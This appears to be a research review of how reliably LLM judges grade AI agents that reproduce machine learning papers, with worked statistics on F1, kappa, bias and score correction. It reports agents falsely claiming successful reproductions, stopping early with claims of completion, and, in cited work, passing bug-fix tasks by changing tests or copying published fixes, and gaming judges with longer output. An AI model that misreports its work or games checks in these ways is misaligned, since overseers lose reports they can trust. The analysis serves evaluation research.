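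The count of 143 is probably an underestimate. The rules flagged only runs with little activity, so they would have missed an agent that ran many commands and produced a wrong analysis. The audit also did not check for scores that were too low. Liu and colleagues also had human experts score 100 of the judged runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores differed from the experts' by 0.098 on average before the audit's corrections and by 0.049 after them, so about half of the average error remained.

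None of these tasks was machine learning research, but PaperBench has some of the same conditions. Its judge receives the whole rubric, the paper with its results and, for some papers, reference notes that the agent never gets. The judge could mistake any of these for the agent's work, though we can't tell from the audit how often that happens.

### When agents report success

PaperBench's judge also reads the agent's READMEs and other documents when grading all three types of requirement. If an agent mistakenly writes that it has reproduced a result, the judge sees a longer version of the "correct code" comment. Starace and colleagues read some of the agents' logs from the benchmark's first experiment and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, saying either that it had finished the whole replication or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve.

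In RECLAIM, each agent ends its run by reporting whether it believes it reproduced the result, and the researchers' software could read this report in 359 of the 400 runs. Agents claimed success in 128 runs, while the auditor found 73 successes among all 400. Some successful runs did not include a claim of success, so the auditor confirmed fewer than 73 of the 128 claims.

The errors differed by agent. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only ten of its runs, so at least 33 of its claims (77%) were unsupported. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four agents, claimed only 19 reproductions while the auditor confirmed 27, so it did not claim at least eight of its successes, although some of those runs may have lacked a readable report. The auditor can have confirmed at most 19 of DeepSeek's claims and at most 46 of the other three agents' claims, so at least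 63 of the 128 claims, almost half, were unsupported.

Some of these disagreements may be about the threshold. Salunkhe and colleagues found 76 runs in which the agent ran a faithful experiment but got a result outside the tolerance, and an agent might reasonably describe a near miss as a success. The auditor can also be wrong. Even so, the agents' claims would be a poor substitute for a check, and they would distort comparisons. MiniMax had the lowest average score of the four agents but claimed more than twice as many successes as DeepSeek, which had the highest.

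RECLAIM's auditor treats reports as unverified, which is harder to do when a report is the main thing to grade. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MLReplicate, a benchmark of 45 papers written by automated research systems. MLReplicate does not check the experiments behind the papers. Its automated review accepted ten of them, but 59% of the human reviews of those ten papers pointed out claims that were invented or unsupported.

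### What happens when developers optimise against a judge

The errors described so far arise when a judge misreads an agent's work. They could grow if developers use the judge's scores to improve the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more common. If an LLM judge sets the reward, every false pass reinforces the behaviour that produced it, whether the agent used a better method or wrote a longer README.

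In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that tests, rubrics and judges are all stand-ins for what a person wants, and that training widens the gap between the stand-in and the real aim. The team considers LLM judges practical to use at scale and able to reflect much of a person's intent, but vulnerable to exploitation as the model being trained improves. For web page design, it trained models with rubrics covering function, appearance, layout and ease of use. When judges only read the source code, models could gain reward by writing more. A judge that opened the page in a browser and used it like a visitor resisted this.

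That result supports giving more weight to evidence from running the code, but agents can still exploit a reward based on running code. The team also trained agents to fix software bugs, using automatic tests as the reward. Some agents passed by finding the published fix or changing the tests. After the team removed badly specified tasks and began monitoring how agents worked, the share of tasks solved by these shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of a standard benchmark, and the share solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both figures are shares of the same tasks, the apparent success rate, which combines them, fell from 69% to 61% even though the agents properly solved more tasks.

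Developers can also optimise against a judge without any training, by trying several prompts and keeping the one that scores best. PaperBench scores can change substantially with the prompt and scaffold. When Starace and colleagues stopped agents from finishing early and told them to work in small steps, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Nothing suggests that o1's gain came from false passes, and stopping agents from quitting early is a sensible improvement. But a developer who chose between prompts by score alone could not tell whether the best-scoring prompt had led to better experiments or just more reassuring comments.

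PaperBench limits the problem by hiding its rubrics from agents, so they can't write code to match particular requirements. Agents could still learn habits that LLM judges tend to reward while training on other tasks. Someone could also exploit a judge's biases deliberately, and Starace and colleagues list testing judges with adversarial submissions as future work.

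## How well automated judges agree with human graders

Developers usually test an LLM judge by having people grade some of the same work and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. They tend to report agreement as a single number, most often F1. A high F1 means the judge makes few errors, but it does not show whether those errors raise or lower scores.

### What F1 measures and what it leaves out

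Suppose a submission meets 40 of a rubric's 100 equally weighted requirements, according to a human grader who makes no mistakes. Three judges grade the same submission.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 34 | 39 | 30 |
| False passes | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| False fails | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Correct fails | 52 | 45 | 58 |
| **Score the judge reports** | 42% | 54% | 32% |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
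| Recall | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are right, which for judge A is 34 out of 42. Recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of met requirements that the judge passes, which for judge A is 34 out of 40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and it simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × correct passes ÷ (all passes + all requirements truly met)

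Judge A's F1 is 68 ÷ 82, or 0.83. Judges B and C have the same F1, but for a submission that deserves 40%, B reports 54% because almost all its errors are false passes, and C reports 32% because its errors are mostly false fails. Judge A's false passes and false fails nearly cancel. In this example, a judge with an F1 of 0.83 could report any score from about 28% to about 56%.

Cohen's kappa compares how often two graders agree with how often they would agree by luck:

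kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Judge A and the human agree on 86 of the 100 requirements. If judge A and the human passed 42% and 40% of requirements at random, they would agree on 51.6%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.516) ÷ (1 − 0.516), or 0.71. Kappa doesn't show the direction of error either. Judge C has the highest kappa of the three, but its score is eight points off, while judge A's is two points off.

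If a benchmark publishes both precision and recall, readers can tell whether its judge gives too many passes or too few. Recall divided by precision equals the number of passes the judge gave divided by the number it should have given. That ratio is 1.05 for judge A, 1.35 for judge B and 0.80 for judge C.

F1 also depends on the share of requirements that submissions meet. Judge A passes 85% of the requirements that the submission meets and fails 87% of those it doesn't. On a weaker submission that meets only 10 of the 100 requirements, the same rates would give about 8.5 correct passes and 12 false passes, and F1 would fall to 0.56. An F1 measured on one set of submissions is therefore a poor guide to the judge's F1 on another set in which agents met a very different share of the requirements.

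### JudgeEval

PaperBench includes JudgeEval, a test of its automated judge. Starace and colleagues built it from partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. The replications were either new code or modified versions of the original authors' code, which the team often found incomplete or buggy. People graded every leaf of each rubric by hand, and the team treated those grades as correct. Several models then graded the same leaves using PaperBench's judging prompt. The team calculated measures of agreement for each paper and averaged them over the five.

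| Judge | F1, all types | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

The team chose o3-mini because it was nearly as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. They call it a reasonable stand-in for a human judge but acknowledge that it is less accurate than an expert.

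The overall figure of 0.83 is an average across requirement types on which the judge's reliability varies widely. Checking whether a number matches the paper's is fairly easy, and even GPT-4o-mini, which was close to guessing on Execution, scored 0.78 on Result Match. Code Development is the hardest type for four of the five models, plausibly because the judge has to decide whether code is correct without seeing it run. o3-mini scored 0.72 on it, about halfway between random guessing and perfect agreement. Starace and colleagues consider this score acceptable for tracking signal and describe performance as relatively stable across the three types, which seems generous for a range from 0.72 to 0.94.

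The judge agrees least with human graders on code requirements, which matter most for the published scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned nearly all of its points on them, and Code-Dev scores count only code requirements.

JudgeEval provides mild evidence that LLM judges are not generally lenient about research code. o3-mini's precision and recall were both 0.83, which suggests that it passed about as many requirements as the human graders did. None of the five models had higher recall than precision, which would have been a sign of leniency. o1-mini had the largest gap, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.76, so it probably passed about a tenth fewer requirements than the humans.

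Starace and colleagues give precision and recall only for all types together. A judge that passed too much code and failed too many results could show the same balance between precision and recall. Agents earn their points mostly on code, so readers need these figures for Code Development in particular. Averaging over papers can also hide a judge that is too generous on one paper and too harsh on another.

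The test replications also differ from what agents submitted. They probably met about half of their requirements, because a random guesser's precision equals the share of requirements that are met, and in JudgeEval it was 0.49. The best agent in the first experiment scored 21.0%, and some scored under 5%. A judge with the same error rates would have a lower F1 on the agents' submissions, and a larger share of its errors would be false passes. The style of the work may also differ, since agents often write confident documentation for code that doesn't work, and someone adapting the original repository has less reason to.

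Five papers is also a small sample, because one misunderstanding of a paper's method can produce dozens of wrong grades on related leaves. Starace and colleagues say the difference between o1 and o3-mini may be noise.

The judge's score of 0.83 against human grades is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how well two people agree when they grade the same submission. If two experts would agree at 0.85, the judge is about as good as a second expert, and much of the remaining disagreement comes from ambiguous requirements. If they would agree at 0.97, the judge makes many errors that a person would not. The human grades may also contain errors, which would make a good judge look worse than it is.

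The o3-mini version tested in JudgeEval dates from January 2025, and newer models are probably better judges, as Starace and colleagues expected. Newer agents also write longer and more finished repositories, where an error is more likely to be a wrong detail in working code than a missing file. JudgeEval supports only the claim that o3-mini roughly matched one set of human grades on five partial replications, with no overall lean towards passing. It can't show how much undeserved credit the same judge would give a current agent's code.

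### Later tests on reproduced papers

Salunkhe and colleagues tested RECLAIM's auditor on the benchmark's real agent runs, which avoids the problem of unrepresentative submissions. Three people divided up the runs and graded them with the same evidence and rubric as the auditor, without seeing its scores. With the human verdicts as ground truth, the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 of 0.82.

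The auditor passed 73 runs, and the paper reports this as its headline number of reproductions. That number could be noticeably too high, noticeably too low or about right, because the paper gives no precision, recall or table of counts. An F1 of 0.82 would fit if the humans had passed only 51 runs, all among the auditor's 73, which would mean 22 false passes. It would also fit if the humans had passed 106, including all 73, which would mean 33 false fails. If the humans also passed 73, there were about 13 errors in each direction, and the auditor and the humans agreed on about 93% of runs, with a kappa of 0.78.

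Salunkhe and colleagues compare the F1 of 0.82 for RECLAIM's auditor with the 0.83 for PaperBench's judge, but the two scores have different baselines. Grading RECLAIM's runs by coin toss would give an F1 of about 0.27, because few runs succeed, compared with 0.49 for guessing on PaperBench's JudgeEval. Relative to chance, RECLAIM's auditor did better.

RECLAIM's auditor judges a run's procedure as well as whether its result hits the target. A run that hits the target but departs from the paper's procedure gets an 8, and counts as reproduced, if the evidence shows that the departure doesn't affect the measured quantity. If the auditor can't resolve the departure, the run gets a 7 and doesn't count. Two careful people could disagree about which score a run deserves. Of the auditor's 73 passes, 52 got exactly 8, the lowest passing mark, so a slightly stricter grader could reject many of them.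 Only one human graded each run, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed on these cases.

*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on the task where PaperBench's judge did worst, deciding from the code alone whether it does what the paper describes. The benchmark breaks 30 machine learning papers into 1,491 small claims, each about one implementation decision, such as a threshold or a step in an algorithm. GPT-5.5 looked for matching code in each agent's repository and gave each claim one of five marks.

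| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The code implements the whole claim correctly |
| 0.75 | The core is correct, with a small deviation |
| 0.5 | The main logic is there, but an important step is missing |
| 0.25 | The code replaces the core mechanism with a different one |
| 0 | The code is absent or contradicts the paper |

The team then checked a sample of 200 of the judge's marks by hand and agreed with about 87% of them. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 82% and 91%. Most disagreements concerned formulas and algorithms, where it was hard to choose between 0.5 and 0.25, so many of them changed a claim's score by only a quarter of a point.

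This looks better than JudgeEval's result for code, but the check was easier for the judge to pass. Hu and colleagues describe verifying the judge's scores against the evidence, rather than grading the claims without seeing the judge's answer. People shown a plausible mark with an explanation may accept it even if they would not have given it themselves. This kind of check is also more likely to catch a false pass than a false fail. A reviewer can catch a wrongly credited function by opening the file the judge cites, but the judge can't cite a function it overlooked, so the reviewer would have to search the whole repository to find it.

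The submissions were also weak, with an average mark of 0.221, and 7,034 of the judge's 17,892 marks (39%) were zero. Graders usually agree more easily that something is missing from a repository than that a formula is subtly wrong. Hu and colleagues do not say whether the judge more often marked too high or too low.

### Two grades or three

Many requirements are neither fully met nor fully missed, so a rubric could let the judge give partial credit. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects agreement with human graders. Its benchmark covers "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports, so the judges read prose rather than code. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 requests. Three commercial systems answered every request, and nine expert annotators graded the resulting 303 reports. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were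 the automated judges.

Judges and annotators chose among three grades: satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied. The team measured agreement by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each grade. They then merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" and measured agreement again.

| System that wrote the reports | Agreement, three grades | Agreement, two grades | Score, three grades | Score, two grades |
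|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.53–0.57 | 0.73–0.76 | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 0.53–0.56 | 0.72–0.74 | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 0.53–0.56 | 0.72–0.72 | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Across the three judges, agreement with human graders was nearly 20 points higher when the rubric had two grades than when it also allowed partial credit. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

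The drop is partly arithmetic. Merging two grades removes every disagreement between them, so the rate of exact agreement cannot fall. Random guessing also gives a macro F1 of about 0.33 with three equally common grades and 0.50 with two. And macro F1 weights all grades equally, so hypothetical F1 scores of 0.70 for "satisfied", 0.65 for "not satisfied" and 0.30 for "partially satisfied" would average 0.55, even if the middle grade were rare. The experiment shows that judges and people often disagree about which work deserves partial credit. The two-grade results came from regrouping the verdicts, so they are not evidence that judges grade more carefully when they have only two options.

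A two-grade scale is also ambiguous, because someone still has to decide whether a half-met criterion passes. Under three grades, such a criterion earns half its weight. Counting it as a failure under two grades lowered scores by 6 to 8 points, and counting it as a pass would raise them by the same amount above the three-grade scores. Gemini would score 73.9% if half-met criteria counted as passes, compared with 61.5% if they counted as failures. The human annotators and a judge could agree about everything in a report and still give scores 12 to 16 points apart if they treated half-met criteria in these opposite ways.

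PaperBench has the judge mark every leaf as either met or unmet. It argues that few leaves should be half-met because they are small. It also tested having the judge give a whole branch of the rubric a score between 0 and 1. On one JudgeEval submission, collapsing everything below the third level of the tree gave nearly the same total as grading every leaf, at a tenth of the cost. PaperBench describes this as preliminary and reports cases where it worked badly. The totals could match because errors cancelled out, so the match is weak evidence that the judge graded each branch well.

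The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. Adding short examples to a criterion, such as a policy or study that would count, raised two-grade agreement by one to three points. Having an LLM rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is barely better than guessing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the experts' criteria. Benchmark developers who use an LLM to write or polish their rubrics might therefore make the judge much less reliable without noticing.

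The best agreement between human graders suggests roughly how well a judge could do. Sharma and colleagues put their judges at least 12 to 17 points below it, which implies that people reached nearly 0.9 on this kind of task. If experts agree about as well on research code, JudgeEval's 0.83 would be modestly below human agreement and its 0.72 for Code Development far below. But checking a loss function differs from judging whether a report mentions a treatment's side effects, so human agreement on code could be higher or lower.

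### Do judges give too much credit or too little?

Studies disagree on whether automated judges are more lenient or stricter than human graders, among those that report a direction. *BLUEX v2* found that most of its judge's errors were false passes, while *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* and *SecRespond* found that their judges were stricter than the experts they were compared with. Several differences between the studies could explain these opposite results, even if the judges were equally capable.

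One is the quality of the work. The table shows how judge A from the first example would grade three submissions if it kept passing 85% of met requirements and failing 87% of unmet ones.

| Requirements truly met, out of 100 | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 90 | 1.3 | 13.5 |

A judge can give false passes only to unmet requirements and false fails only to met ones, so the same judge looks lenient on weak work, balanced on middling work and strict on strong work. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same judge if one tested it on strong answers and the other on weak ones. The direction of error may also change over time, since false passes should become rarer and false fails more common if agents get better at writing research code and the judge's error rates stay the same.

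The judge's instructions also matter. RECLAIM tells its auditor to be adversarial and to expect low scores. If the auditor records a serious breach, such as a number copied from the paper, the scoring program sets the score to zero regardless of the auditor's overall judgment. RECLAIM zeroed 55 runs, all but a few through that rule. PaperBench's more neutral prompt asks the judge to describe a correct solution, compare the submission with that description, and then decide. An adversarial prompt probably produces fewer false passes but more false fails, though neither benchmark tried both prompts on the same submissions.

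Judges and experts may also read a requirement differently. A judge that takes the wording literally can fail an answer that an expert would accept as equivalent, as in the earlier case of an answer that lacked an unnecessary phrase. A judge can also be too lenient if the requirement is vague and the submission uses the right vocabulary. Experts also disagree with each other. One who knows what the paper's authors were trying to do might forgive a small omission, while another might fail the submission because the omission would ruin the experiment. If the human graders were unusually lenient, an accurate judge would look strict.

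A lenient judge can also lower scores, depending on the rubric. ResearchRubrics includes criteria with negative weights, which describe faults such as a factual error. A judge that marks criteria as satisfied too readily inflates the score on ordinary criteria but wrongly deducts points on these.

It is unclear whether judge errors raise or lower the scores of agents that reproduce papers. JudgeEval suggests that false passes and false fails roughly balance, but its submissions were probably better than the agents'. RECLAIM and SA-Bench don't show which kind of error is more common. Early agents' work was weak, which is a reason to expect that most judging errors in their PaperBench scores are false passes. But this is inferred from error rates on other submissions, and nobody appears to have checked it by regrading a sample of those agents' code requirements by hand.

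### Agreement among judges

Human grading is slow, so developers sometimes use several LLM judges and treat agreement among them as a sign that the grades are sound. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether increasing that agreement also brings the judges' grades closer to human grades.

The researchers used a panel of five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5.5 also split each rubric into separate clauses, and the judges applied every clause to a small set of examples. The researchers picked the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and Opus 5.5 rewrote them using the examples the judges had disagreed on and the reasons they gave. As a control, the researchers gave an equal number of other clauses the same treatment. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before the main experiment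 and never used human grades to choose or edit clauses.

The panel then graded three sets of work that people had already graded: news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench, and chat replies from USR. The researchers measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two graders. To measure agreement with the human graders, they used rank correlations for the summaries and chat replies and macro F1 for the medical conversations.

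| Work graded | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chat replies | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. On the news summaries, clearer wording made the judges agree with each other more, and the gain over the control was just as large, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. But the judges did not agree more with the experts. On the other two sets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the researchers' preset criteria. The fall for medical conversations was not significant after they corrected for nine tests.

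The control results are consistent with this. On all three sets, judges agreed with people slightly less after the disputed clauses were edited than after the others were, though each difference could be due to chance. One explanation is that judges guess differently about what people want when a clause is vague, and rewriting it makes them all adopt the editor's guess, so they agree on the wrong answer if the editor is wrong. Han and Kim also cite earlier work arguing that judges can agree because they rely on the same surface features.

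Judges from one company may be especially likely to agree with each other. On all three sets, the three Claude models agreed with each other more than three small models from different companies did. The two groups also differ in model size, which could explain the gap, but a panel of related models is probably weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

None of this work was machine learning research. The medical conversations are closest to PaperBench's format, because the judge decides whether a response meets a written criterion. The original rubric gave an alpha of only 0.375 on these conversations, so the judges disagreed a good deal even on yes-or-no questions. Han and Kim note that physicians disagree about these conversations too, which limits how well any judge can do. Changing the prompt made more difference than rewriting the rubric. HealthBench's official grading prompt,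 which asks for an explanation before the verdict, gave a macro F1 of 0.619, about six points below the original rubric in the researchers' own format.

These results are a reason for caution when a second LLM audits the first. If both make the same mistake, the audit will confirm it. Human grading of even a small sample, such as the 100 runs that experts scored for OmniStepBench, can expose these shared mistakes, while a third or fourth model might not.

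Judges also agree less readily on how high a score should be than on which system did better. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a test of AI-Researcher, a system that writes its own papers, in which the share of papers judged comparable to human work ranged from 13.64% to 81.82% depending on which model judged them. Rankings can be steadier. In ResearchRubrics, switching to the stricter two-grade rule lowered every system's score by 6 to 8 points but did not change their order, with Gemini first, OpenAI second and Perplexity third.

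That is weak evidence, since it covers only three systems and a change of grading rule, not of judge. Gemini led OpenAI by less than two points under either rule. A ranking stays the same under a new judge if that judge is stricter or more lenient with every agent to about the same degree. In OmniStepBench, undeserved points went mostly to the weaker models, so an audit could change the order as well as the scores. Even where the order holds, a lenient judge can still distort the gap between a subtask score and an end-to-end score, because that gap depends on the size of each score.

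## How judge errors change a score and a gap between scores

Two error rates and the quality of the submission determine how far a judge's mistakes move a score. Let p be the share of requirements that a submission truly meets. The judge passes some of these, at a rate equal to its sensitivity. It also wrongly passes some of the others, at a rate of 1 − specificity, which is its false-pass rate. Together these give the score that the benchmark reports:

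reported score = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

### From the true score to the reported score

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, and grades three submissions on 100 equally weighted requirements.

| True score | Met requirements passed | Unmet requirements passed | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 50% | 45 | 5 | 50% |
| 80% | 72 | 2 | 74% |

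This judge is equally likely to misjudge met and unmet requirements, but its errors nearly triple the weakest score and lower the strongest. A submission that meets no requirements would score 10%.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

reported score = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

With no true progress, the reported score equals the false-pass rate. Each point of true progress then raises the reported score by less than one point. The increase per point is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. Here it is 0.8, so an agent whose true score improves from 5% to 80% appears to gain 60 points instead of 75.

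Judge errors inflate scores when the true score is below a certain point and deflate them when it is above that point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this crossover as the false-pass rate divided by the sum of the false-pass and false-fail rates. The crossover is at 50% if the two rates are equal, and at 75% if the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones.

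The crossover can be much higher. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short answers to science questions from known facts, so the correct verdict on every checklist item was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of them. It passed 10.4% of the missing facts and failed only 0.1% of those present, which puts the crossover at about 99%. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with explaining the expansion valve, though the answer never mentioned a valve. The judge may have failed so few correct items because the facts appeared in the answers word for word. Correct research code is harder to recognise, so false fails are probably more common there.

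In a weighted rubric, p is the share of the weight that the submission truly earned, and the error rates in the formula need to be weighted the same way. A judge that makes most of its mistakes on a few heavily weighted requirements can distort the score far more than its unweighted error rate suggests.

### When a gap shrinks and when it grows

If the judge has the same error rates on two scores, the false-pass rate adds the same starting amount to both and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

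reported gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

With both rates at 0.9, the judge would report a true gap of 75 points as 60, a fifth smaller. For example, over many submissions that truly earn 75% on code and 0% on the final result, it would report averages of 70% and 10%. If a program checked the final result without error, the reported gap would be 70 points.

The gap can grow if the judge is looser on code than on results. Suppose that an agent truly meets 30% of the code requirements and 1% of the result requirements. These error rates are illustrative:

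| Type | True score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 30% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 44.5% |
| Results | 1% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.9% |
| Gap | 29 points | | | 43 points |

The judge's false passes add 17.5 points to the code score and its false fails remove 3, for a net gain of 14.5 points. Its errors add only about one point to the results score, so about a third of the reported gap between the two scores comes from grading errors.

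For agents that still meet 1% of the results requirements, the same judge widens the gap between code and results scores if they truly meet less than about 69% of the code requirements, and narrows it above that. At 60%, the judge's scores would show a gap of 62 points instead of 59. At 90%, they would show 82 points instead of 89. A reader comparing these two agents would underestimate how much the gap grows as coding improves.

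False fails have little effect on the results score when almost no results are correct, because the judge has few correct results to reject. They matter much more under an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a task has 12 requirements and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95. If its errors are independent, it will pass all 12 requirements on only 54% of the submissions that meet them all (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54), while the average score on those submissions will fall by only five points. If an agent finishes some of its tasks, false fails can therefore make the gap between its average score and its completion rate look larger than it is.

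### Which way judges err on code

The evidence on whether LLM judges are more lenient on code is mixed. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code completions, compared human scores on 450 completions with scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could not run the code. The scores differed by more than two points on 50 completions, and the judge's score was too high on 31 of these. In 19 of the 31, the code looked plausible but had a subtle mistake, such as an off-by-one boundary. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of proposed bug fixes, reports 25 disagreements with the human consensus, of which 22 were false positives.

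Other studies find the opposite. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on three sets of short programs, and the models often rejected correct code. The problem became severe when prompts asked for more elaborate reviews. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) also finds that LLM judges tend to underrate programs.

Who wrote the code may explain part of the difference. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), every judge significantly underrated code written by humans, while the average bias towards each LLM's code was positive. JudgeEval's replications did not come from agents' runs, so if PaperBench's judge has the same tendency, its false-pass rate on agents' code is higher than the rate measured on JudgeEval.

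### Correcting a score when the error rates are known

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction, which solves the formula for p:

true score = (reported score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the illustrative code score, the correction is (0.445 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ 0.65, which recovers the 30%. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, as do *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

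Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs. The researchers estimated its error rates from a random 10% of the pairs and corrected its scores on the rest, repeating this 100 times. The correction reduced bias for all six chatbots they studied. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

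The intervals are wide because the correction divides by Youden's J, which magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. Suppose experts regrade 200 randomly chosen code requirements from the illustrative agent and find that 60 are met. If the judge has graded a very large number of requirements, the corrected score is 30%, plus or minus about 8.5 points. The experts' grades alone are more precise, giving 30% plus or minus about 6.4 points. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grading alone. One was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

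Benchmark developers could save money by measuring the error rates once and reusing them for every agent, but this only works if the rates stay the same. A wrong specificity can produce impossible scores. For example, correcting the illustrative results score of 1.9% with the specificity for code gives −33%. Medical researchers sometimes set negative estimates to zero, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, but a strongly negative estimate suggests that the error rates don't fit the data.

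If a judge finds no positive cases, the formula cannot estimate how many it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that checked conversations with customer-service style transaction agents for defects. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23, and the formula gives an estimate of zero or less. PaperBench's judge gave several models 0.0% on result requirements, and no correction can show whether the judge missed any successes.

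There is no obvious way to get the error rates without human grades. Zhu calculated KR-20, a common measure of test reliability that indicates how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it did not reflect the judge's mistakes. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Agreement between several judges can't replace human grades either. Han and Kim found that their judges came to agree more with each other but not with people.

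### Error rates that differ between agents

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when researchers reuse one set of judge error rates for two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam-style questions from MMLU-Pro, and another LLM judged the answers. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

With Mistral Large as the judge, Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). This made the mistake worse because a shared correction divides the raw difference by J, and 12.7 divided by 0.38 is 33. The division can enlarge a difference, but it cannot reverse one that points the wrong way unless the judge is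 worse than guessing.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from Gemma 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from human grades on a sample of a model's own answers and adjusts them using the judge's verdicts, relying on the judge less when it is inaccurate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too large, and its interval excluded the true difference.

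The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the human-graded sample as on the work being scored, but it still works if the sample is stronger or weaker than that work. PPI++ needs a sample that resembles the work being scored. This is easier to arrange for research agents, because developers can draw requirements at random from each agent's own submissions, but it costs more because experts have to grade a new sample for every agent.

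In OmniStepBench, judge errors varied between agents, and undeserved credit went mostly to the weaker models. Agents may also differ in style. If confident comments make a judge more likely to give credit, the judge would make more false passes on an agent that writes many of them.

### Why thousands of requirements don't average the errors out

Random judge errors tend to average out over PaperBench's 8,316 requirements, but bias does not. If a judge passes 25% of unmet requirements, the illustrative code score will settle at 44.5% instead of 30%, however many requirements the rubric has. PaperBench's error bars do not include this bias. Starace and colleagues report Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as 21.0% ± 0.8, based on the variation between three runs, but a judge that is too lenient would be too lenient in all three.

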